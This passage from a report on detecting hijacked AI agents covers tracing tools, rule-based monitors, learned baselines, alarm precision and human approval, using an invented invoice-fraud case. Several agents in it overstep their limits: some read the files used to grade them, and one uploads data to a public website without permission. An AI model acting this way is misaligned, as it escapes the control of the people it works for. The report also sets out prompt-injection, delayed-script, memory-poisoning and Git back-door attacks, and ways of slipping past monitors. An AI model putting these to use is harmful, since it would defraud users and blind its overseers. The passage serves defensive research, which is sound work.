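| SIEVE | AgentLure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.1% → 5.9% | 100% → 97.5% |
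| Certificates | Invented tasks, three models | No comparison → 0% | No comparison → 0% |

The certificate system completed none of its 108 honest trials without review. It turned 36 into drafts, and in most of the others the model had sent a malformed call. When Zhu and Wang recalculated their results with stricter limits, all 40 unsafe drafts disappeared, but the number of useful drafts fell from 36 to 15.

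SARA reduced the share of honest tasks completed by more on AgentDyn, where tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way. Rigid plans work even less well for such tasks. IPIGuard, which fixes the agent's tool calls in a graph before it starts, let through 2.8% of AgentLure attacks, fewer than SIEVE, but the agent completed only 42.5% of honest tasks.

SIEVE appears to reduce completion of legitimate tasks the least, but its test was easier in one way. A second model answered for the user whenever SIEVE asked for confirmation, so the completion figures don't include the time and attention a real employee would spend on those questions.

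### Proof of identity

Official guidance has focused on identifying an agent and its user or operator. NIST wants entitlements tied to that user or operator, but they would still cover every task the user gives the agent. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, which Zhu and Wang cite, also recommends monitoring systems in operation and assessing the tools built into them. The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol includes guidance on authorisation, but Zhu and Wang point out that it has no standard check on whether a request justifies the effect of a call.

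Better proof of identity can even be harmful if the recipient treats it as a reason for trust. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which an orchestrator agent divides a task among four helper agents. They gave one helper a risky goal and varied the labels showing which model each helper ran on. The orchestrator obtained the risky helper's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly showed which helpers belonged to its own model family, and in 74.6% when the researchers reversed those labels.

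Forged labels seem to call for attestation, which proves that a label is genuine. Mao and colleagues tried it with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, in three agent frameworks, and also tried hiding the labels. They scored the harm left at the end of each task, with higher numbers being worse:

| Framework | Ordinary labels | Attested labels | Hidden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
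| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |

Attestation raised the harm score in every framework. Mao and colleagues say this is because attestation makes a label more credible, so the orchestrator trusts the risky helper more. But the increase in OpenClaw was tiny, and hiding the labels also raised the score in the other two frameworks. Attestation also improved some measures, including how well the orchestrator noticed risks in OpenCode and Pi. The study tested only one orchestrator, so its results are weak evidence that attestation generally causes harm.

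They are better evidence that attestation doesn't solve the problem. The orchestrator can learn from a genuine label which model a helper runs on, but not what goal someone has put in the helper's context.

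## Can irregular behaviour be recognised against a record of normal behaviour?

When an intruder makes the current request, limits built from that request can't help, but a company can compare what an agent does today with what it usually does. The company needs a baseline, meaning a record or model of normal behaviour, and the baseline can't include anything the company didn't log.

### What the record has to contain

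An agent's work leaves two kinds of record. The agent's own software writes an application log of the prompts, the model's plans and the tool calls. A system monitor records the effects on the computer, such as which programs started, which files they opened and which network addresses they contacted.

Neither the agent's log nor the system record is enough alone. In an example from *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent follows a planted instruction to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploads the user's private login keys to a stranger's server and then performs the check the user expected. The agent's log shows one command that finished successfully. The system record shows a program opening a key file and contacting an unfamiliar address, but not what led the agent to run it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system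 monitor can't distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a hijacked agent writing a malicious one.

For the Northgate invoice, the system record is weaker than the agent's log, because only the log would hold the account number and the email it came from.

Many companies lack a complete record of their agents' actions. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) takes its headline figure from a survey by Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security. In the same survey, 53% of engineers logged their agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. A baseline for one of those accounts would mix the engineer's behaviour with the agent's. @IT's *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」 約半数が経験する“暴走”、浮上する3つの盲点* reports a survey of more than 380 organisations by another vendor, Salt Security. Only 12.5% could trace every agent from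 the first instruction to the final result, and more than 60% needed hours or days of manual work to find out what a given agent had done the day before.

### Linking the model's words to their effects

AgentSight, the tool that Zheng and colleagues built, joins the two records without changing the agent. It uses eBPF, a facility for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system). It works like this:

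1. One probe attaches to the encryption library and copies the agent's traffic with its model while the text is still readable.
2. A second probe records system events, such as programs starting, files opening and network connections, for the agent and every process it starts.
3. The software links the two streams using three clues. It checks whether a process descends from the agent, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether a filename, address or command from the response reappears in the action.
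4. A second language model reads the joined record and rates how suspicious it is.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on Claude Code, which they told to download and build a program. The program's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions, with high confidence, as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. A test of one attack can't establish a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Across three ordinary tasks, AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%.

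On the server of Northgate's customer, AgentSight would record the false email going to the model, the payment call coming back, and the connection to the bank. The judge at step 4 would therefore receive the email, unlike AlignmentCheck. It would still have to treat the email's claims as possibly false, and an attacker could address text to the judge as well as to the agent. AgentSight also works only on a computer that the company controls, so it couldn't have recorded ShadowLeak, where the agent ran on OpenAI's servers. And some model providers encrypt the reasoning they return, as Bühler and colleagues note, so the copied traffic may show the model's actions but not its reasons.

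The time window and the process family tree both fail when an attack is delayed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and adds it to cron, the system's scheduler. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. AgentSight could not link that connection to the agent, because cron doesn't descend from the agent and an hour is far longer than the half-second window.

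AgentLoupe, presented at a workshop that ended on 2 October 2026, attaches the link to the files themselves. When its probe detects a new prompt, the kernel numbers that exchange with the model, and any process the agent starts inherits the number. When a numbered process writes a file, the file gets the number, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. In the cron example, the script still has the original exchange's number when the scheduler runs it.

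Such labels could spread to almost everything on the machine. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new number for each independent prompt and keeps a reference to the old one. In a second case study, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file of standing guidance that coding agents read when they start work. Another session later opened the file and ran the planted command in response to an ordinary request, and the reference connected the two sessions.

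AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often its labels spread too far or miss a link. They compared it with AgentSight only on speed, and they infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks. That inference is convincing for the scheduler, since AgentSight doesn't record processes outside the agent's family tree.

### Fixed rules at the system boundary

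Once a company has a good record, the simplest norm to check it against is a short list of things no agent should do. AgentSpy, which Bühler and colleagues released in October 2026, takes this approach for security. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls of the agent and of every program it starts. Deterministic rules then raise an alarm in four situations:

- A program reads passwords, keys or other secrets.
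- A program changes or deletes files outside the agent's workspace.
- A program runs from an untrusted location or gains extra privileges.
- A program contacts a domain that isn't on the task's list of permitted ones.

None of this involves learning. The norm is a written one, as in the specification-based detection that Golumbeck recommends for agents.

The test used five attacks hidden in agent skills, one each for stealing data, destroying data, denying service, installing malware and planting a back door. Bühler and colleagues ran each attack five times, and each task five times without the planted instruction, for 50 runs in all. They chose an agent model that earlier work had found easy to attack. The model carried out the planted behaviour in 18 of the 25 attack runs. AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18 and raised no alarm in the other 32 runs.

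All four missed attacks were back doors. The script added a new remote (an address to which the agent could later send its code) to the project's Git settings. Changing those settings is allowed inside the workspace, and the agent never sent anything, so no rule applied. Bühler and colleagues suggest a special rule against new remotes for tasks that don't need one. The breakdown by kind of attack is more informative than the overall detection rate of 78%, because AgentSpy caught every completed attack of four kinds and none of the fifth. It raised no false alarms in 32 runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, and the runs covered only five tasks.

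These rules suit coding agents, whose legitimate work mostly stays inside one folder. An accounts agent contacts the bank and the mail server in every run, so both would be on its list of permitted domains. Run C would break no rule, and neither would Run B, because the company's own mail server sends the folder.

### Short windows of calls

A detector can compare a program's actions with a record of its past behaviour instead of a list of forbidden acts. Stephanie Forrest and colleagues described one of the simplest versions of this method in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They recorded the system calls of Unix programs such as the mail program sendmail, slid a short window along each record, and stored the patterns of calls inside the window as the program's normal profile. They found that the profile was stable in normal use and that several known intrusions produced patterns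 it didn't contain.

The method can also be applied to an agent's tool calls. The 1996 version stored which calls followed each other at each distance within the window. The example below stores whole windows, as the same group did in later work, because they are easier to show and give the same results here. The baseline comes from two honest runs, run A and one in which the agent has to search twice before it finds the invoice. Each window holds three items, and the marks for the start and end of a run count as items.

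| Window | Run A | Honest run with two searches | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, search, open | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| start, search, search | | Yes | | |
| search, search, open | | Yes | | |
| search, open, pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| open, pay, end | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| open, pay, forward | | | **New** | |
| pay, forward, end | | | **New** | |

Two of run B's four windows are new, so the detector would flag it. Run C contains no new windows. The overreach would look more irregular than either attack, because four of its seven windows would be new if the agent opened and paid the two older invoices one after the other.

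The company could split the payment call into "pay known account" and "pay new account". Run C would then add two new windows, just as run B does. An honest payment after Northgate changed banks would also add two new windows. Once the company had accepted that payment and added it to the baseline, a thief's later payment to a new account would no longer stand out.

The approach also depends on the agent having few tools. Four tools can form 64 different windows of three calls, and a month of legitimate work might cover all the ones that matter. Fifty tools can form 125,000, so a general assistant would keep producing new windows while doing legitimate work. Sendmail was easier to profile because its code permits only certain sequences, whereas an agent's next call depends on text that nobody has seen before.

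### Learning the order of steps and the reasons for them

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve both problems by allowing for harmless changes in the order of calls and checking what each call contains. It uses only the log of a gateway between the agent and its tools, which records each call's inputs, outputs and place in the sequence. The gateway needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

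Their main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up keywords for the symptoms, analyses the patient's description, and then consults one or more departments. A patient with ankle pain and low mood might go to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. A window detector could treat the second order as new. TraceAegis handles it in four steps:

1. It compares many normal runs and assigns each tool to a level. Tools that appear in either order, such as the two departments, share a level.
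2. It splits each run into units that pass down the levels. The run above becomes one unit ending in orthopaedics and another ending in psychiatry.
3. A language model turns each unit into a rule with a condition, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges similar rules. After more examples the condition might read "knee pain or arm pain".
4. For a new run, the software checks whether each unit has occurred before. If all of them have, a language model checks whether the conditions hold.

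A run that consults a department before looking up the symptoms fails the check on order. A run that looks up the symptoms first but then sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes that check but fails the one on conditions.

Liu and colleagues built a test set around this agent and another that submits purchasing requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs contained a sequence never seen in normal use, and half contained a familiar sequence that made no sense for the request. They gave TraceAegis five different language models in turn and compared it with the same models judging the runs alone. The table gives F1 scores, on which 1 is perfect:

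| Language model | Clinic: model alone → TraceAegis | Purchasing: model alone → TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 → 0.814 | 0.512 → 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 → 0.948 | 0.648 → 0.936 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 → 0.897 | 0.543 → 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 → 0.942 | 0.846 → 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 → 0.965 | 0.842 → 0.932 |

The gain was especially large for familiar sequences that made no sense. With DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent, TraceAegis found 148 of the 150, while the model alone found 113. Splitting runs into units mattered most. Without it, the F1 score with GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.948 to 0.499, because rules learned from whole runs mixed several medical departments together. Removing the conditions instead lowered the score only to 0.892.

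The scores imply that the evaluation used about as many normal runs as abnormal ones, which is a far higher share of attacks than a company would face. The same scores imply a false alarm rate on the clinic agent of about 3% with DeepSeek-V3 and 8% with GPT-OSS-120B. Both agents also follow a fixed workflow, which is the easiest kind of behaviour to learn.

In a further test, staff at a technology company attacked an agent that looks for security flaws in code. The agent normally works in five stages, ending with running the code and then writing the report. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write the report before running the code, and also run a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such altered sequences, or 94.3%. That figure covers only attacks, so it doesn't measure how often the agent's legitimate work would have raised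 an alarm.

Run B should fail the check on the order of actions, provided the agent had never forwarded a folder after a payment. Run C would pass that check, so catching it would depend on the conditions. If the learned rule listed the accounts previously paid for Northgate's invoices, the false account would not be on the list. But a model that has seen only knees and arms, and sensibly accepts elbow pain as a reason for choosing orthopaedics, might also accept a new account number that comes with an explanation.

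"Abnormal" in this work also covers innocent faults, so an alarm does not necessarily mean an attack. Liu and colleagues, for example, include a tool that mistakenly maps a cough to psychiatry.

### How much honest runs differ

AgentSpy's second analysis measures how consistently an agent behaves. It counts the commands, files and network hosts in each run and converts the counts to proportions. For one type of resource $T$, the similarity of runs $a$ and $b$ is

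$$\text{sim}_T(a,b) = \frac{\sum_r \min(a_r, b_r)}{\sum_r \max(a_r, b_r)}$$

where $a_r$ is the share of resource $r$ in run $a$, and $b_r$ is its share in run $b$. Two runs that use the same resources in the same proportions score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0. The overall figure is the average for commands, files and hosts.

Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each on three models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated runs of the same task had an average similarity of only 0.60. When the researchers mixed in runs of a different task, the average fell to 0.30. Across all three models, unmixed sets scored higher than mixed ones in 92.2% of comparisons. This was a fairly easy test because the researchers paired each task with the one least similar to it.

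A hijacked run is much harder to separate from honest runs because most of it is the honest task. Suppose an honest run accesses 20 files once each, and a hijacked copy accesses the same 20 and one more. Their file similarity is 20/22, or 0.91, far above the usual similarity of two honest runs. A detector that measured overall resemblance would miss the extra file, even if that file held every company password, so the detector has to look for the particular new resource.

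Honest agents also use resources that their tasks don't require. Two reviewers found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests. Some agents consulted irrelevant websites, and others explored the machine or read the files used to grade them. Outside the experiment, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had uploaded data to a public website without permission to get a web address it could cite. The upload would look like theft in a network log. Bühler and colleagues mention this case to show how much a correct result can hide.

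### Baselines made for people

Security products already profile employees' behaviour in the company's central logs. This is called user and entity behaviour analytics, and it works because people have regular habits. Vendors are now extending it to agents, and Hunt, chief product officer of the security company Securonix, calls the result agent and entity behaviour analytics.

Several of the usual warning signs in employees' accounts are of little use for agents. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security executive at Exabeam, notes that an agent may legitimately work at 3 a.m. and contact dozens of services within seconds. Either would be worth checking in an employee's account. An agent's permissions may also grow quickly, from fetching information to starting business processes, and each change makes part of the record of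 its normal behaviour obsolete.

Hunt nevertheless lists unusual operating times among the signs of trouble, and for some agents he is probably right. The Northgate agent acts only when an employee types a request, so a payment at 3 a.m. would be odd. Checking whether a request came before the payment is a better test, since a thief could easily wait until morning.

Model updates can make an agent's baseline out of date, a problem that employee baselines never had. In Bühler and colleagues' experiment, the same agent software took a median of 103 seconds per task with GPT-5.6 Terra and 413 seconds with GLM-5.3 Flash. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent read the grading files in 6 of the 27 tasks it always passed, but with the other two models it read them in none of the tasks it always passed. If a company replaced one of these models with another, its agent's speed and file use could change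 suddenly with no attacker involved. The company would have to collect a new baseline, and until then it would be comparing the new model's behaviour with the old model's.

Some features remain useful after such a change, because they depend on the job more than on the model:

| Feature | Value for an agent | What it would show in runs B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of activity | Low, unless the agent works to a schedule | Nothing |
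| Speed | Low | Nothing |
| Volume of data or money | Fair, if the job is steady | B: a whole folder leaves. C: the usual sum |
| Recipients | High, if the agent deals with a stable group | B: a new address. C: a new account |
| Rarely used tools | High for a narrow job | B: forwarding. C: nothing |
| Order of actions | Fair, since honest runs vary | B: an extra step after payment. C: nothing |

Hunt recommends considering several changes together, which helps detect an agent that suddenly opens unfamiliar systems and retrieves more data than usual. It doesn't help with run C, where only the recipient changes. He also warns that a departure from the usual pattern may reflect misuse, a stolen account, a gradual change in configuration, or a legitimate new use of the agent.

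### Slow changes and delayed attacks

A baseline has to be updated as the business changes, and an attacker can exploit the updates. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when an agent's monthly payments exceed the previous month's by more than 10%. A thief who increases the total by 9% a month never triggers it, and after eight months the total has almost doubled. A fixed baseline would catch the thief but would also flag a growing company. In Shavit's tests, a profile of earlier sessions also missed most of the attack calls when a user's tasks changed gradually.

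*TraceAegis* has a related weakness. New data can add relations to its model of tool order but never remove them. This keeps the baseline stable as the software learns, but if a hijacked run gets into the training data, the model will accept that run's sequence of tools until someone finds the run, removes it and rebuilds the model.

Other attacks don't affect the agent's behaviour for weeks. Chu describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory during a routine search and affects an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. In the Northgate example, an outsider could send a message in March that persuades the agent to save a false account number in its notes. In May the agent would look up the number in its notes and pay that account. If the company had collected its baseline in April, the baseline would already include the poisoned note.

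Planting such a memory appears feasible. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that used only ordinary queries to write false entries into agents' memories, and this step succeeded 98.2% of the time. Little is known about how well detectors recognise the later effects. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tests attacks that build up across sessions or stay inactive until triggered.

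The back door that AgentSpy missed was dormant in this sense. The new Git address would do harm only when the agent next sent its code there. AgentSpy should then raise an alarm, unless the address was on the task's permitted list. In the case of the poisoned note, the payment in May would not cross any such boundary.

AgentLoupe's labels are the most promising of these tools because they can connect the payment in May to the session in March that wrote the note. This works only if the agent's notes are files on a machine that AgentLoupe monitors. Users can set labels to expire to reduce clutter, and an attacker could then break the connection by waiting until the label expires. Even with the label intact, the company would know to trace the payment only after something else had raised suspicion about it.

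### How many companies know what is normal?

In a November 2026 survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, 43.6% said they had difficulty defining normal behaviour for their agents, IT Brew reported. The survey came from Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software and so benefits if companies think they have this problem. The survey measured how confident respondents felt, not how many attacks their baselines caught.

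Accounts of the survey differ slightly. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) puts the share unable to establish safe baselines for agents at 46%, though this figure may come from a separate question. However, 87% of security teams told Abnormal AI that behavioural baselining was mostly or fully in operation at their organisation. The two results are compatible if those baselines mainly cover people. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that current detection tools lean towards human behaviour.

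Titus attributes much of the difficulty to companies not knowing which agents they have or who is responsible for them. The Palo Alto Networks survey supports this view, as 43% of organisations had found agents or automated workflows running without security approval in the past year, and only 9% could automatically discover and classify such activity across their cloud systems. She advises companies to list their agents and give each one an owner, who would define its normal behaviour.

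An owner can write down what counts as normal for an agent before it has any history. Someone in the accounts department could list which suppliers the Northgate agent pays, which tools it needs and where it may send mail. A new agent has to start with a written norm like this, because a baseline learned in its first weeks would rest on a handful of runs that nobody had yet checked for attacks.

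## How many alarms would be false, and what should follow an alarm?

Attacks on agents are probably rare compared with honest work, so a detector that does well in a test can still raise mostly false alarms at a company. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, depends on three numbers. These are the share of all actions that are malicious ($\pi$, the base rate), the share of malicious actions that the detector flags ($D$, the detection rate), and the share of legitimate actions that it flags ($F$, the false alarm rate). Bayes' rule combines them:

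$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

The top of the fraction is the rate of real alarms, and the bottom is the rate of all alarms.

### Ten attacks in a million actions

Suppose a large company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them malicious. A detector flags 99% of the malicious actions and 1% of the legitimate ones. Each day it raises about 10 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.1%. At five minutes per alarm, analysts would need more than 800 hours a day to check them all.

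| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

The false alarm rate must fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half of all alarms to be real. Catching more attacks hardly helps, because a detector that caught every attack would add only one real alarm every ten days.

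Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about a small office network that produced 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day that each left ten records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught 70% of intrusions and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms would be real. When he compared this false alarm rate with published results, several detectors had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close.

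Axelsson expected most operators to lose faith in a detector by the time half of its alarms were false. He based this on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had done similar experiments with security staff.

The figure of 10 in a million is an assumption, and precision depends heavily on the base rate. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) calculates precision for a detector that catches 98% of attacks on agents' memories and has a 1% false alarm rate. Its precision would be 92% if one case in ten were an attack, 50% if one in a hundred were, and 1% if one in ten thousand were.

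Most tests of agent detectors include a far higher share of attacks than a company is likely to face. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven published evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Abbasi and colleagues then calculated how Meta's AlignmentCheck would perform if 2% of sessions contained a successful hijacking. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17.3% of honest ones, so 9.6% of its alarms would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8% of honest sessions, and 32% of its alarms would be correct. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 392 honest sessions. On AgentDrift, a benchmark of machine-written sessions, the same Claude judge flagged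 31.3% of the sessions without an attack, and 5.4% of its alarms would be correct.

Precision also depends on how closely honest work resembles an attack. One of the simpler detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had a precision of 11.7% when all the honest sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them were designed to be hard to tell from attacks. A company whose suppliers often change banks would similarly see more false alarms than one whose suppliers never do.

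### From 98,380 skills to 157

Searching in stages can make a low base rate manageable. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for malicious agent skills, the add-on packages of instructions and code, in two public registries:

| Stage | Skills remaining | Share later confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the registries | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Suspicious code or instructions | 4,287 | 3.7% |
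| Suspicious behaviour when run | 762 | 20.6% |
| Confirmed by two reviewers | 157 | 100% |

The first stage searched each skill's code and text for 14 patterns, with a language model's help. The second ran the remaining candidates in isolated containers for up to a minute, with fake passwords and keys for them to steal. Two researchers then reviewed all 762 skills that had done something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the 605 they rejected were harmless security tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The registries removed all 157 malicious skills.

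The percentages for the early stages could be much too low. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, code that acts only under conditions the one-minute test did not produce. If all of that code is malicious, about 95% of the 4,287 candidates were malicious, and the first scan was far more precise than the table indicates.

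Liu and colleagues also report a precision of 99.6% for the whole process, but half of the 300 skills in that test were malicious, and the harmless half came from skills that the first scan had not flagged. The figure is therefore weak evidence of precision across a whole registry.

A registry can also wait for a careful answer. The automated stages took about 72 hours, and the reviewers could ask for more evidence when they disagreed. An agent's payment usually can't be held that long, and a company whose detector raises 10,000 alarms a day can't have two experts review each one.

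### Combining signals and judging whole sessions

A company can require two detectors to agree before anyone investigates. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{D_1}{F_1} \times \frac{D_2}{F_2}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that an action is malicious when both detectors have flagged it. If each detector catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate, each alarm multiplies the odds that the action is malicious by 99. In the example with a million actions, two such detectors would both flag about 10 attacks and 100 honest actions, a precision of 9%. Three would all flag about 10 attacks and one honest action, a precision of 91%.

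The calculation assumes that the detectors raise false alarms independently, which is doubtful for agents. When Northgate really changes banks, a payment profile flags the new account, a provenance rule flags a number that came from an email, and a cautious judge model may flag both. If the second detector flags half of the honest actions that the first flagged, 5,000 false alarms remain and precision is only 0.2%.

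*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* reports that its detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of honest activity, because honest agents also consult their memories before they act. Also checking whether the recipient was outside the organisation did not solve the problem.

Requiring two detectors to agree also misses attacks that only one of them can detect. In run C, a payment profile would flag the new account, but AlignmentCheck would probably flag nothing, so a rule that needed both would let the payment through. Raising an alarm when either detector flags something avoids this but adds their false alarms together. A more careful combination can still do worse than one of its parts. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-generated images, found that a combined detector had 9.4 times the false alarm rate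 of a single one. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of the combined detector's.

Combining signals helps more when they rest on different evidence. For example, a bank's record of who owns an account does not depend on anything in the agent's mailbox.

Judging whole sessions instead of single actions reduces the number of decisions. Suppose the million actions belong to 50,000 sessions of 20 actions each, and the 10 malicious actions fall in 10 different sessions. A 1% false alarm rate per session then produces about 500 false alarms a day instead of 10,000, and precision rises from 0.1% to 1.9%.

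This gain assumes that a detector can read 20 actions and still wrongly flag only 1% of honest sessions. If it checks each action separately and flags any session with at least one alarm, it will flag about 18% of honest sessions, or 9,000 a day. To stay at 1%, it has to use the extra context, for example by noticing that a strange search led to an ordinary payment. A verdict on a finished session also comes too late to stop a payment, so Abbasi and colleagues describe their tests as audits after the fact.

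### Why fixed attacks make defences look better

Most attack success rates in this field come from attacks that researchers wrote in advance and used unchanged against every defence, so a detector can learn to recognise those particular attacks. Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions they used and in none of the honest ones. A rule that only searched for those strings would separate the two almost perfectly without examining what a hijacked agent does.

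Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, even though some of the same designs were almost perfect when trained and tested on a single benchmark. AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither, ranked AgentDojo's hijacked sessions well above its honest ones. This is encouraging for the approach of comparing an agent's actions with the user's request, but the result may overstate how well AlignmentCheck works, because Meta had evaluated its instructions on AgentDojo.

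Newer models also resist many old attacks, as the tests with GPT-5.2 showed. *AgentShield* tried a second benchmark, but fewer than 1% of the attacks in it succeeded against current models, which left too few for the detector to catch.

Defences perform much worse against adaptive attacks. *AgentShield* cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks got past all 12 defences tested, with success rates above 90%. Yet only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included an adaptive attacker.

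### When is it worth holding an action?

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on if the response is cheap. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is malicious, given everything the company knows about it. Let $C$ be the cost of holding a legitimate action and $L$ the loss from a malicious one. Holding the action costs $(1-p)C$ on average, and letting it through costs $pL$. Holding is therefore cheaper when

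$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

For the €4,180 payment, if a needless hold costs €5 in delay and staff time, the threshold is 5/4,185, or about 0.12%. For a harmless read, such as opening a public web page, the possible loss might be €1, and the threshold is then 83%. (Opening a file of passwords is not harmless in this sense, because it may be the first step in a theft.)

In the example with a million actions, about 0.1% of alarms were real. If that figure applied to this payment, it would be just below the threshold, and the company should let the payment through. But 0.1% is an average over every kind of action, including searches that a thief has little interest in. Suppose all 10 malicious actions are payments, and the agents make 20,000 payments a day. One payment in 2,000 is then malicious, and an alarm raises the probability to 4.7%, far above the threshold. At that base rate, the company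 would even do well to hold every payment above about €10,000, whether or not there was an alarm.

The formula is correct only if a hold always prevents the loss. If the check during the hold catches an attack with probability $r$, the threshold becomes $C/(C+rL)$. For the Northgate payment, if the employee doing the check catches one attack in ten, the threshold rises from 0.12% to about 1.2%.

A threshold of 0.12% also allows up to 836 needless holds for each theft. Each hold may be worth the €5 it costs, but a person who had to examine them all would probably stop looking closely long before reaching the theft. Low thresholds work best with automatic checks, with a person reviewing only the few cases that remain suspicious.

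### Delay and a second channel

Delay is the response that takes the least staff time, because software can hold a payment for an hour without anyone looking at it. The hold has to start automatically, since agents driven by tools such as ARTEX can reach valuable data within minutes, and even Hugging Face's improved alerting takes minutes to reach a person.

A delay only helps if someone learns something before it ends. In run B, the company could use the time to check the outside address before the supplier folder leaves. In run C, it might wait a day and learn nothing, because Northgate has no reason yet to complain that its money is missing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies built on waiting as a middle course between acting on every alarm, which is expensive when most are false, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

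Someone at the company can get the missing information through a second channel, by phoning Northgate on a number already in the supplier register and asking whether it has changed banks. The call works even if the thief has broken into Northgate's real mailbox, because the thief would also have to control its phone. It also distinguishes run C from an honest change of bank, which none of the automatic checks can do reliably.

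The case for the phone call rests on this reasoning, because none of the agent defences described so far was tested with one. The company can make fewer calls by phoning only when an account is new. If 2% of its payments go to new accounts, it makes one call for every 50 payments, and once Northgate has confirmed its account, the company doesn't need to call about that account again.

### What a person has to see before approving

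Many agent products ask the user to approve risky steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems and found that most ask for approval of individual commands or calls, which can lead to many requests.

People often stop answering them with care. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that the approval step had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of questions in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. (Some reports had both problems.)

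Asking fewer questions isn't enough to fix this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules for what the agent could do, what it could never do, and when it had to ask. They received fewer requests about overreaching actions than participants in the other groups, but approved more of those actions. Their agents carried out 148 overreaching actions, and the participants had personally approved 133 of them.

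*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or deadline pressure rather than growing trust. A company should therefore be careful about using past approvals as a baseline for what its staff want. The study also suggests that permission requests should show whether the action can be undone.

For run C, a request that reads "Pay €4,180 to Northgate Supplies?" is almost useless. The employee asked for exactly that, and the name "Northgate" is only what the agent believes about the account. Several of the products that Choi and colleagues tested had the same weakness. To give the employee a fair chance, the request would have to show something like this (the account numbers are invented):

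| Detail | What it shows in run C | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
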